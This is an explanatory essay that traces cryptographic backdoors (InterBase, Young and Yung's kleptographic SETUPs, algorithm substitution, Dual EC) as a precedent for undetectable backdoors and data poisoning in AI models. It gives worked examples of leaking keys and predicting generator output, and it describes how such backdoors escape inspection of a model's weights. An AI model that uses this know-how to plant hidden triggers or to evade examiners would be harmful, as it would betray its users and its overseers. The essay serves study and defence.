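# Backdoored Cryptography as a Precedent for Undetectable Backdoors in AI Models

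## What a hidden backdoor is and why cryptographers' experience bears on AI models

A backdoor is a hidden way to defeat or control a system, put there on purpose by someone who made or altered it. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to build a backdoor that only its maker can use. Many of them believe that Dual EC, an algorithm for producing random numbers, contained one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote Dual EC, and the US standards body NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. In 2022 four computer scientists proved that machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, can carry backdoors that also rely on cryptography, and they mentioned the older history as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on what a backdoor hides and from whom.

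### Master passwords and asymmetric backdoors

The simplest backdoor is a master password. The software company Borland shipped one in its database program InterBase for about seven years. When Borland added user accounts in 1994, its engineers stored the account names and passwords in a database inside InterBase. The program had to open that database to check a user, but it also had to check a user before it could open the database. Schneier recounted in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons* (2001) that the engineers solved this by writing a fixed user name, "politically", and a fixed password, "correct", into the program. Anyone who typed the two words could open any InterBase database. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001), Borland's own maintainers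 had put the account there, and a server's owner could not change the password or delete the account with normal commands.

Borland published the program's source code in July 2000. A German developer found the password six months later, and people were reportedly scanning for vulnerable servers within days of the announcement. Schneier compared the hidden password to a house key under the mat, which is fairly safe while nobody knows about it but makes the lock useless once everybody does. The seven years without a public report are weak evidence that the backdoor was safe, since the programmers knew the password all along and could have told others. Such a password also doesn't take long to find once somebody looks. Threatpost reported that in December 2015 the security firm Fox-IT needed six hours to find one in Juniper's firewalls, although its author had disguised it as debugging code.

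An asymmetric backdoor avoids this weakness because only the holder of a secret key can use it, even after others have read its full design. It doesn't work like a password, and understanding how it works takes a little cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Multiplying the primes 6,841 and 7,919 to get 54,173,879 takes a minute with a pencil. Finding the two primes from 54,173,879 takes far longer, and when the primes have several hundred digits each, no known method on an ordinary computer finishes in any useful time. A trapdoor is secret information that makes the reversal easy. In this example, either prime is a trapdoor, because dividing the product by it gives the other.

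Public-key cryptography uses this asymmetry to create a pair of keys. The owner picks a secret, the private key, and computes from it a public key that she can share with anyone. Other people encrypt messages with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt them. In a related technique, digital signatures, the owner signs a message with her private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge a new one. In both uses, the owner can easily compute the public key from the private key, but anyone else would have to do the much harder reverse computation to recover the private key.

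Suppose the manufacturer of an encryption device puts its own public key inside the device. The device encrypts each customer's secret key under that public key and hides the result in its normal output. An engineer who takes the device apart will find the public key and the procedure that leaks the secret keys. She will know that the manufacturer is stealing its customers' keys, but she still won't be able to read their messages. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung developed such designs in 1996 and 1997. They named the field kleptography, the study of using cryptography to steal secrets securely and unnoticed from inside cryptographic systems.

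Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, use "control" to mean how well a saboteur can limit who exploits a weakness, even after it becomes public. They rate Dual EC high on control because an outsider would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to exploit it. They contrast it with a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that came with the Debian operating system from September 2006 to May 2008. A maintainer had removed some lines that his debugging tools flagged as probable bugs, which left the library's random number generator with only 15 bits of unpredictability, or 32,768 possibilities, few enough for anyone to try them all. He seems to have weakened the generator by accident, so the flaw was not strictly a backdoor. A saboteur who had planned it would have had a good excuse, but could not have kept criminals and rival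 intelligence services from exploiting it too.

### Random numbers, and what it means to look random

Most of this history involves random numbers because secret keys have to be unpredictable. Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short secret seed into many numbers that should look random to anyone without the seed. Someone who can predict these numbers can often work out the keys that programs make from them.

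A crude way to arrange this is to fix the seed in the source code. The maker can then calculate customers' private keys, but so can a reverse engineer who reads the seed. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* points out that the maker therefore loses exclusive access. Dual EC allows a subtler method. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that the algorithm's designer could easily have chosen its constants to make all of its outputs predictable to the designer. Other people can't predict the outputs just by reading the constants.

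"Looks random" has an exact meaning here. Take two sources of data, P and Q, and an efficient test A, meaning an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, where n is roughly the length of the secret key. Give A a sample Z from one of the sources and let it answer 1 or 0. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient A, the gap

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|

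is negligible: for large enough n it is smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse polynomial. A test that answers 1 on 51% of samples from P and 50% of samples from Q, however large n is, has a gap of 0.01. That is small but not negligible, and an examiner who ran the test on some tens of thousands of samples could tell the sources apart.

Two sources can meet this definition and still differ enormously. A generator that expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and detect the difference. The definition only rules out detecting it with a feasible amount of work, assuming that some particular mathematical problem is hard.

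### What an examiner of a neural network can see

A neural network computes its answer by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples, which it often takes in random order. So training also needs random numbers, and someone has to supply them.

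A reader of InterBase's source code could find the password because it was written as a word and labeled as a password, but an AI model's weights are numbers without labels. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, experts don't understand why these models work as well as they do, which makes it hard to understand how someone might manipulate them.

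Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir published the 2022 proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They illustrate the danger with a bank that hires an invented company, Snoogle, to train a program that approves or refuses loans. Snoogle delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can get any applicant's loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this as a service. The bank tests the program on real files and finds nothing wrong, because files altered in just this way almost never occur among them.

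Formally, their backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a classifier h̃, which outputs +1 or −1, and returns it with a backdoor key bk. Activate takes any input x together with bk and returns a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if h̃ is computationally indistinguishable from a classifier produced by honest training.

How much undetectability guarantees depends on what the examiner can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot find it. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient examiner can find it even with the complete description of the model, including all the weights. (Much of the literature on attacking models uses the same two terms for what the attacker can see.) Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability for any model by adding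 a check for digital signatures, and white-box undetectability for certain simple networks by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

### The appeal to cryptographic history

Goldwasser and colleagues briefly connect these results to the older cases in their survey of related work. They write that backdoors in cryptographic algorithms have been a concern for decades. They call a 1997 paper by Young and Yung prescient because it formalised cryptographic backdoors and discussed how cryptographic techniques can insert them, "resonating with the high order bits of our work". They add that concern about NIST's standards grew with the Snowden revelations and "the consequent discovery" of the Dual EC backdoor.

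"High order bits" is programmers' slang for the most important part, so on this account the two lines of work share only the main idea that cryptography can be used to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues do not build their constructions from Young and Yung's, and they do not argue that what happened with Dual EC will happen again with AI models.

The chronology is also wrong. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the agency's documents in 2013, but the source that Goldwasser and colleagues cite for the discovery is a 2007 talk by Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft. The mathematical possibility had been public for six years before the leak, which led more people to believe that somebody had used it.

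Others have put the connection more strongly. Vaikuntanathan himself, quoted in BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, called Dual EC one of the most notorious examples of a backdoor and said that it "was shown to be backdoored". *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, describes Young and Yung's approach as "very similar" to its own. The two approaches share an idea, but establishing close similarity would require comparing their mechanisms and what examiners could discover in each case.

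The parallel has at least one limit. Researchers have planted most of their backdoors in language models through data poisoning, in which the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever an input fits a secret rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a backdoor cannot be asymmetric if the secret rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. Any training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples also learns it from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either.

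Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single secret position, and both did no better than chance when recovering the rule amounted to a hard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to get, and it covers working out the rule, not detecting that one exists. It does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' work, where the secret enters through the training randomness. The cryptographic precedent therefore bears mainly on attackers who can tamper with that randomness or write into the weights directly, and much less on those who can only plant bad labels.

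### Four questions to ask of every case

Disputes about suspected backdoors tend to run several things together, and it helps to ask separately:

1. Does a trapdoor exist?
2. Does anyone hold its key?
3. Can inspection settle either point?
4. Can an outsider take the backdoor over?

These questions are easy to answer for InterBase, but not for most of the interesting cases. InterBase's source code showed that the secret existed and that Borland's programmers knew it, and anyone who read the code could use the secret.

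Dual EC shows why whether a secret number exists and whether anyone has it are separate questions. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that a number linking two of the standard's constants must mathematically exist, and that anyone who knows it can predict the generator's future output. They did not know whether the designer had that number, and they explicitly declined to say that NIST had put in a backdoor on purpose. If nobody ever had the number, Dual EC had a trapdoor but no backdoor, and the constants look the same whether or not anyone had it.

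Evidence about who holds a key must therefore come from outside the algorithm, and it is seldom conclusive. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that with suspected backdoors "you never really get absolute proof", because some innocent explanation can always be made to fit. He looks for patterns of unlikely coincidences instead.

Hidden backdoors differ in how much inspection can reveal. Young and Yung's designs leave a device's outputs looking normal but, as Schneier and colleagues note, are not meant to be hidden from someone who can read the implementation, so they matter mainly for closed hardware. Dual EC's constants were public, so anyone could see that a trapdoor existed and argue about who had the key. A white-box undetectable backdoor in an AI model is harder to detect by inspection than either of these, because even an examiner who has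 every weight cannot efficiently tell whether it is there.

An asymmetric backdoor keeps out people who only read the design, but it does not necessarily keep out someone who can change the system. An intruder may re-key the backdoor by replacing the public value inside it with his own, so that his secret opens it and the original maker's no longer does. Someone may also watch the backdoor in use and copy what he sees. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing examples of altered inputs does not help an observer make new ones. Their signature-based construction has this property. Their white-box undetectable backdoor for simple cosine networks does not, because an observer who has seen one altered input can activate the backdoor on any other input.

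## Key generators that leak their own keys: Young and Yung's designs of 1996 and 1997

Young and Yung designed their asymmetric backdoors while the US government was asking the public to trust sealed encryption hardware. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but still let investigators with legal authority listen to them. Its algorithm, Skipjack, would stay classified. The government offered to show it to a panel of outside experts, and everyone else would have to rely on the panel's findings. The privacy organisation EPIC pointed out that the NSA had designed Skipjack even though Congress had passed a law in 1987 to limit the agency's role in civilian standards.

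*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the government's access to Clipper worked. Each chip had its own unit key, and two agencies were each to hold one share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, the key for that call encrypted under the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. Investigators could read the serial number, collect the two shares, and combine them into the unit key to recover the key for the call. To stop people from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field with a valid checksum. But Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that a user could keep trying fields until one passed, because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The two chips would then communicate normally, and investigators would intercept a field with nothing useful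 in it. The NSA published Skipjack, Clipper's cipher, in 1998, after the government had abandoned the chip.

The government had announced this access, so it was not a backdoor in the sense used here. Young and Yung worried about what else a sealed chip might do. Clipper had a sister chip for computer data, Capstone. The fact sheet *Capstone Chip Technology* lists a signature algorithm, a key exchange algorithm and a random number generator among the chip's functions. Its owner would therefore rely on it to generate secret numbers without being able to look inside. The subtitle of Young and Yung's 1996 paper was *Should We Trust Capstone?* They argued that users who saw only the chip's outputs could not have found a backdoor if it had one, but they did not claim to have found one.

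Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had given a broader warning in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a doctored compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password, and whenever it compiled a new compiler, it added the code that made it do both. The source code of both programs looked clean. Young and Yung cite the lecture and apply its lesson to cryptography, where people routinely use programs and devices they have not examined. But anyone who found Thompson's password in the compiled program could have used it, and Young and Yung wanted to show that a manufacturer could build a backdoor without this weakness.

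### What a SETUP has to do

They called their kind of backdoor a SETUP, for Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection. Let C be a cryptosystem with a public specification and C′ the manufacturer's altered version. C′ is a SETUP if it meets these conditions:

1. C′ takes the inputs that the specification of C prescribes.
2. C′ runs efficiently and contains the attacker's public encryption function E.
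3. C′ does not contain the matching decryption function D, which only the attacker knows.
4. The outputs of C′ fit the specification of C, and the attacker can easily extract a user's secret from them.
5. To everyone except the attacker, the outputs of C and C′ are computationally indistinguishable.
6. People who open the device and learn exactly how C′ works still cannot compute users' past or future keys.

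Young and Yung explain in *Kleptography* that a designer must therefore prove both that the altered system still protects its user against everyone but the attacker and that only the attacker can use the hidden channel inside it.

In 1997 Young and Yung distinguished three grades of SETUP. A weak SETUP relaxes the fifth condition, so the owner of the device, who knows her own private key, may be able to tell from the outputs that something is wrong. A regular SETUP meets the full definition above, so even the owner notices nothing while the device stays closed. An engineer who opens it learns the method and the attacker's public key, and may be able to use them to test which keys came from the altered algorithm. With a strong SETUP, even someone who takes the device apart between uses cannot compute the stolen keys or, if the device alters only some keys, tell which ones it altered.

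Young and Yung (2006), in *A Space Efficient Backdoor in RSA and Its Applications*, consider a manufacturer that puts the SETUP into only some of its units. An engineer who opens one of these units learns everything about the attack, but she still cannot tell from the outputs of the remaining sealed units which ones contain it, so she would have to open them all.

Even a strong SETUP is undetectable only under black-box access, because the attacker's public key is visible in the code. Even after someone discovers the backdoor, only the attacker can recover the stolen keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the teaching program JCrypTool includes several of these attacks, so a student can run one and read how it works.

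### Stealing RSA keys

RSA is the best-known public-key system. A user picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product n and a public exponent e. Others encrypt a message m as mᵉ mod n, the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n. To decrypt, the user raises the result to a private exponent d, again mod n. The user chooses d so that ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who can factor n can compute d.

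The mathematics leaves e almost free, since it only must not share a factor with (p − 1)(q − 1). Young and Yung's simplest attack uses this freedom. The manufacturer makes an RSA key of its own, with modulus N, public exponent E and private exponent D, and builds N and E into the device. The device picks p and q honestly, but instead of choosing e at random it sets

e = p^E mod N.

The public exponent e, which the victim publishes as part of her key, is one of her primes encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. If e shares a factor with (p − 1)(q − 1), the device picks new primes.

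Suppose the attacker has N = 33, E = 3 and D = 7, and the victim's device picks p = 17 and q = 23. Then n = 391, and the device sets e = p^E mod N = 4,913 mod 33 = 29. The key works normally, with private exponent d = 85. The attacker takes e from the victim's public key, computes 29⁷ mod 33 = 17, and divides 391 by 17 to get 23. An engineer who opens the device would find N and E, but at realistic sizes she could not compute D from them. She could still test her own key for the backdoor, because she knows its p and can check whether p^E mod N equals e.

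This version is easy to spot in practice. Encrypting with a large exponent e is slow, so most software uses the same small one for everyone, typically 3 or 65,537. A key generator that gave each customer a different, enormous e would look odd, and a generator that has to use a fixed e cannot hide the ciphertext in it.

Young and Yung hid the leaked information in n. In 1996 they wrote a working program that did this and called it Pretty Awful Privacy, after the popular encryption program Pretty Good Privacy. They give a simple version for 2,048-bit keys, in which the attacker's public key Y has 1,024 bits. The device picks random values of s until H(s) is prime, and uses that prime as p. H is a hash function, a public scrambling function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The device then encrypts s under Y to get a ciphertext c, writes c followed by 1,024 random bits, reads the whole string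 as one number, and divides it by p. If the quotient q is prime, the device publishes n = pq. Otherwise it starts again.

The upper half of n now contains c, because discarding the remainder changes only the lower half, apart from an occasional borrow from the upper half. For a small decimal example, let p = 61, c = 54 and the random digits be 47. Dividing 5,447 by 61 gives 89, remainder 18. Since 89 is prime, n = 61 × 89 = 5,429, which still begins with 54. The attacker takes the upper half of a victim's n, decrypts both it and the next number up (to allow for the borrow), hashes each result and checks which hash divides n.

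Each key made this way looks random on its own, but a collection of them may not. A ciphertext under Y is always smaller than Y, so no modulus from the device can begin with a number larger than Y. If Y is three quarters of 2¹⁰²⁴, for example, every n from the device lies below three quarters of 2²⁰⁴⁸. When both primes begin with two 1 bits, as is common, slightly more than half of honest moduli lie above that value. Twenty keys from the same source would therefore be enough to raise serious suspicion, without anyone opening the device. This kind of bias made the early design detectable, and in 1997 Young and Yung published a method for removing it, so that the hidden ciphertexts look like uniformly random strings.

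The other weakness hurts the attacker more. Since c has to fit into half of n, the attacker's key can be only half as long as the victim's. For the 1,024-bit keys common at the time, this meant a 512-bit key inside the device. That was defensible in 1996, when the largest number factored in RSA Laboratories' public challenge had 430 bits. Young and Yung note that the record in the same challenge had reached 576 bits by December 2003, and they concluded that their design was no longer secure. By then, an engineer who extracted a 512-bit key from a device could have factored it and collected every customer's private key, ending the attacker's exclusive access.

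### Stealing every other Diffie-Hellman key

A designer can fix about half the bits of an RSA modulus, which leaves a lot of room for hidden data. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the other main public-key method of the period, has very little. It lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret over a line that others can hear. They share a large prime p and a base g. Alice picks a secret exponent a and sends gᵃ mod p, and Bob picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the other's number to their own exponent to get gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper who sees gᵃ and gᵇ has no known feasible way to compute gᵃᵇ, a task called the Diffie-Hellman problem.

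Young and Yung's attack exploits a relation between one exchange and the next, so it needs no extra space in the messages. The attacker picks a private key x and puts the public key y = gˣ mod p into Alice's device.

In the first exchange the device behaves honestly. It picks a random exponent a₁, sends A₁ = g^a₁ mod p, and keeps a₁ in memory. For the second exchange it does not pick a random exponent. It computes

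a₂ = H(y^a₁ mod p)

and uses that. The attacker, who only listens, has seen A₁ go by and computes H(A₁ˣ mod p). This is the same number, because y^a₁ and A₁ˣ both equal g^(a₁x). Having a₂, the attacker raises Bob's second message to it and gets the second shared key. In small numbers, take p = 23, g = 5 and x = 6, so that y = 8. If a₁ = 4, Alice sends 5⁴ mod 23 = 4. Her device computes 8⁴ mod 23 = 2, the attacker computes 4⁶ mod 23 = 2, and both feed the 2 into H. In effect Alice's device has carried out a third exchange, with the attacker, without sending anything extra.

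This leaks one of every two keys. The device can also continue the chain by deriving a₃ from a₂ and so on, which leaks t of every t + 1 keys.

The proof that only the attacker can use the leak treats H as an ideal random function and relies on the difficulty of the Diffie-Hellman problem. An engineer who has opened the device knows y and H, and she may have recorded A₁. To find a₂, she has to compute g^(a₁x) from g^a₁ and gˣ, and a program that could do this could also break ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker's secret is therefore as safe as Alice's would be with a device that had no backdoor. However, if a₁ is still in memory when the engineer opens the device, she can compute the next exponent just as the device would. If the device runs a long chain, she can compute the rest of it in the same way, but earlier keys remain protected if the device has erased its old exponents.

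Young and Yung list several systems that variants of their designs work on, including the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm, where the attacker recovers the signing key from two signatures.

Young and Yung used the same idea to repair the RSA attack. They moved the hidden exchange to elliptic curves, sets of points that allow similar arithmetic. The best known attacks are much slower on these curves, so far shorter keys suffice. The device puts its half of an exchange with the attacker into the top bits of n and derives the leading bits of p from the shared secret. With those bits, the attacker can factor n by a known method. The hidden value takes 192 bits, short enough to fit in a 768-bit RSA key.

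Using a single curve would have introduced a new bias. Only about half of all possible values are the x-coordinate of a point on a given curve, so an examiner who knew the curve would notice that the upper part of every n was one of them. Young and Yung removed this bias by using two related curves that together cover every value. They present the result partly as a legitimate product that a large organisation could use to recover its employees' lost keys.

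### Substituted encryption algorithms

Some cryptographers thought all this far-fetched until the Snowden leak. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) then studied a related threat to symmetric encryption, where both sides share one secret key K. In what the paper calls an algorithm-substitution attack, somebody replaces the encryption program with a version that leaks K. *SoK* (Yeh, 2025) treats this as the second main branch of kleptography. The substituted program contains an extra key K̃, which belongs to the eavesdropper, and its ciphertexts must still decrypt normally. To count as undetectable, the attack must also evade tests that use K, since the users have that key.

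The simplest attack uses the initialisation vector, a random number that many encryption methods send openly with each message. The substituted program picks a random bit of K, encrypts it under K̃ along with its position and some random padding, and sends the result as the initialisation vector. The vector looks random to anyone who doesn't have K̃. The eavesdropper gets one bit of K from each message and needs about 620 messages to collect a full 128-bit key.

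Some methods never reveal such a number, but a second attack works on those too. The program encrypts a message, applies a secret one-bit function that depends on K̃ to the ciphertext, and compares the result with the next bit of K. If the two bits differ, it encrypts the same message again with fresh randomness until they match. This takes two tries on average, and 128 messages reveal the whole key. If the method uses r random bits per message, a test given q ciphertexts can detect the attack with an advantage of at most q/2^d, where d = 2ʳ, plus the negligible chance of breaking the secret function. With only seven random bits, the first term is q/2¹²⁸. Bellare and colleagues conclude that randomised encryption that keeps no record between messages is always vulnerable to such attacks.

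The schemes that resist this substitution have unique ciphertexts, meaning that the receiver accepts exactly one ciphertext for a given key, message and position in the conversation. A substituted program whose output still decrypts must therefore produce that ciphertext, so the eavesdropper's advantage is zero, not just negligible. Such schemes use a counter or similar record instead of randomness. Being deterministic is not enough, because the receiver might accept a second ciphertext that an honest sender would never produce. Widely used methods such as GCM can be adapted to have this property.

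The 2014 theorem is correct, but it rules out only one route of attack. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, object to its condition that every ciphertext must decrypt. If the substituted program may very rarely produce a ciphertext that fails to decrypt, which a user would put down to a glitch, no scheme meets the 2014 definition. Armour and Poettering, in *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, leave the sender's program alone and replace the receiver's, and this attack works against the schemes that were supposed to be safe.

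In the main version of these attacks, K̃ is an ordinary secret key, so an engineer who extracts it can also read the traffic. Bellare and colleagues note that replacing it with a public key would restore the attacker's exclusive access and require only small changes to the definitions.

### The post-quantum standards

A large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, so NIST has standardised replacements. These include ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. ML-KEM comes from a design called Kyber.

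Each ML-KEM and ML-DSA public key contains a 32-byte value that should be random, which makes it an obvious place to hide information. In *ML-KEM / ML-DSA expanded key formats and trapdoors* (Lee, 2025), posted to NIST's discussion forum in March 2025, Microsoft engineer Samuel Lee showed how a dishonest hardware vendor could use this value. The device picks 24 random bytes, derives the private key from them, encrypts them under the vendor's secret key along with the markers "trap" and "door", and publishes the result as the 32-byte value. The vendor can then decrypt that value in any public key and, if the markers appear, compute the private key. An engineer who opened the device would find the vendor's key and could do the same, so this is not yet a SETUP. Lee notes that the vendor could use asymmetric encryption instead.

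It is hard to build a hidden channel that also resists quantum computers because, as Xia, Wang and Gu note in *Post-Quantum Backdoor for Kyber-KEM*, no known post-quantum public-key scheme has ciphertexts as short as 32 bytes. Earlier designs kept ciphertexts short by using elliptic curves, which a quantum computer would break.

Xia and colleagues found a way to hide more data in another part of the key. A Kyber public key includes a list of numbers t = As + e, where A is public, s is the secret and e is a list of small random errors. They encrypt the seed of the secret with McEliece, an older post-quantum scheme whose shortest ciphertexts have 768 bits, and store each bit in whether one number in t is even or odd. This requires at least 768 numbers in t, so it works only on the two larger versions of Kyber. If a number in As already has the right parity, the device picks an even error for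 it; otherwise it picks an odd one. Normal errors in these versions run from −2 to 2 and are even exactly half the time. Because a McEliece ciphertext looks like random bits, the chosen errors have the right distribution, and an owner who uses her secret s to compute e sees nothing unusual. Earlier attempts altered t directly and failed this test.

The proof assumes that the owner never sees the seed, from which the standard requires her whole key to be derived. With the seed, she could regenerate the key on another device, which would produce different errors. For this reason, Lee urged standard-setters to have devices export the seed.

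Hardware versions also exist. In *Hardware Implementation of Stealthy and Lightweight Backdoor for CRYSTALS-Kyber*, Mandal, Ravi and colleagues (2025) built a kleptographic module into a Kyber accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. The module took up 2% of the total area. They report that decryption fails no more often than it should and that the chip would easily pass performance and functional tests. These results do not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. Xia and colleagues had found that an earlier Kyber backdoor by Ravi and others could be detected from public information.

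In *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, Idrassi (2026) modified a standard software library so that its ML-DSA signatures carry hidden data and still verify. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a 2,420-byte signature carries 2,272 bytes of hidden data. Reading that data requires part of the signer's private key. The channel could therefore send a great deal out of a device to somebody who already has that part, but it would not give a stranger the key.

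ML-KEM also depends on a new random value that the sender picks for each shared secret. Tehrani, Buchanan and Lemoudden (2026), in *On the Secrecy of the Encapsulation Coin in ML-KEM*, argue that somebody could make this value predictable without outsiders being able to tell, and they compare the weakness to Dual EC. They say explicitly that they are not claiming there is a backdoor.

All of these are demonstrations by researchers. Nobody has publicly shown that a manufacturer sold a key generator containing one of Young and Yung's designs, and Bellare and colleagues said in 2014 that they had no evidence of algorithm substitution in use either. This lack of reports is some evidence that the designs are absent from software that many people have taken apart, since the attacker's public key would be in the code. It is much weaker evidence for sealed chips, which few people open. The closest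 known case is Dual EC, which Young and Yung describe as their chained Diffie-Hellman attack in the form of a random number generator, with the public key printed in the standard.

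## How the Dual EC generator can be predicted by whoever chose its constants

Dual EC keeps a secret number called its state and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It multiplies P by the state to get the next state, and Q by the state to get an output. Anyone who knows how P relates to Q can use an output to work out the next state, and then every later output.

### Adding points on a curve

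The curves in Dual EC consist of the points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. A small example is

y² = x³ + 2x + 2 mod 17.

To add two points, we draw the line through them, find the third point where it meets the curve, and flip the sign of that point's y-coordinate. The line through (5,1) and (6,3) has slope 2 and meets the curve again at (10,11). Since −11 is 6 mod 17, the sum is (10,6). To add a point to itself, we use the tangent at that point.

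The notation kQ means k copies of Q added together. With Q = (5,1), the first nine multiples are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kQ | (5,1) | (6,3) | (10,6) | (3,1) | (9,16) | (16,13) | (0,6) | (13,7) | (7,6) |

The next nine multiples are the same points in reverse order with the sign of y flipped, so 10Q is (7,11) and 18Q is (5,16). The nineteenth is a special point that acts as zero, after which the cycle repeats, so the group has 19 elements.

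A computer can calculate kQ quickly by repeated doubling, even when k is enormous. Working out k from Q and kQ is the discrete logarithm problem. It is trivial with 19 elements, but on P-256, the smallest of the three curves that Dual EC allows, the best known methods need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

### From one output to the next state

Write s(i) for the state at step i, r(i) for the output, and x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A. Dual EC computes

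s(i+1) = x(s(i)P)

r(i) = x(s(i)Q).

The Dual EC generator starts from a secret seed s(0), and its first output comes from r(1). On the P-256 curve, it drops the top 16 bits of each r(i) and releases the other 240 bits (30 bytes).

Now suppose that P = dQ and that an attacker knows d. Ignore the dropped bits for a moment. She sees r(i), the x-coordinate of the point s(i)Q, and uses the curve's equation to find the y-coordinate. There are two possible values, y and −y, but both lead to the same result. She then multiplies the point by d:

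d(s(i)Q) = s(i)(dQ) = s(i)P.

The x-coordinate of s(i)P is s(i+1), the next state. She can now run the public algorithm herself.

In Young and Yung's terms, Q is the base g, P is the attacker's public key, and each output is a message from Alice's device. The next state comes from the secret that the device shares with the attacker.

In the small example, let d = 7, so that P = 7Q = (0,6), and let the seed be 2. The generator produces:

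| i | State s(i) | Output r(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 |

An attacker who sees the output 7 puts x = 7 into the equation and gets y² = 2 mod 17, so y is 6 or 11. She multiplies the point (7,6) by 7 and gets (16,13). The next state is therefore 16, and from it she computes the outputs 10 and 16 before the generator produces them. Using (7,11) instead would have given her (16,4) and the same state.

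NIST (2007) assured readers in the revised standard that nobody could work out s(1) from r(1) without solving the discrete logarithm problem. The attack is consistent with this claim because the attacker computes s(2) directly from r(1), without needing s(1). She can therefore predict later outputs but cannot recover earlier ones.

The 16 dropped bits hardly slow her down, because they have only 65,536 possible values and about half of these give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. For each of the remaining 32,000 or so, she calculates what the generator's next output would be and compares it with the real output. Shumow and Ferguson tested this in 2007 by replacing Q with a point of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

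Green points out in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) that earlier generators of this type discarded between a third and a half of the bits. If Dual EC had dropped half of them, the attacker could not have searched through all the possible values of the missing bits. Releasing so many bits also lets someone without d predict the output slightly better than by guessing. Green puts this advantage at around 0.1%, which is not negligible by cryptographic standards, so Dual EC was a poor pseudorandom generator even if nobody used the backdoor.

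### The key exists whether or not anyone has it

The small group has 19 elements, a prime number, and each of Dual EC's real groups also has a prime number of elements. In a group of prime size, every point except zero is a multiple of every other such point. So however P and Q were chosen, some number d satisfies P = dQ. The trapdoor exists, and the only open question is whether anyone knows d.

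That depends on how the designer chose the points. In the standard, P is the base point that other cryptography on the same curve already uses, so the question is how Q was chosen. A designer who wanted the key could pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and compute d as the inverse of e modulo the size of the group, which a computer can do almost instantly. In the small example, where d is 7, e is 11 because 7 × 11 = 77 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 19. Someone who has only P and Q would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find d.

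A designer who did not want the key could hash a published phrase and turn the result into the point Q. Others could then repeat the calculation and confirm that Q had not been computed from a secret e. NIST did not say how Q had been chosen. An honest designer might have picked a random e and thrown it away, but would have had no way to prove it. Someone who holds d can prove that they have it by predicting a generator's output.

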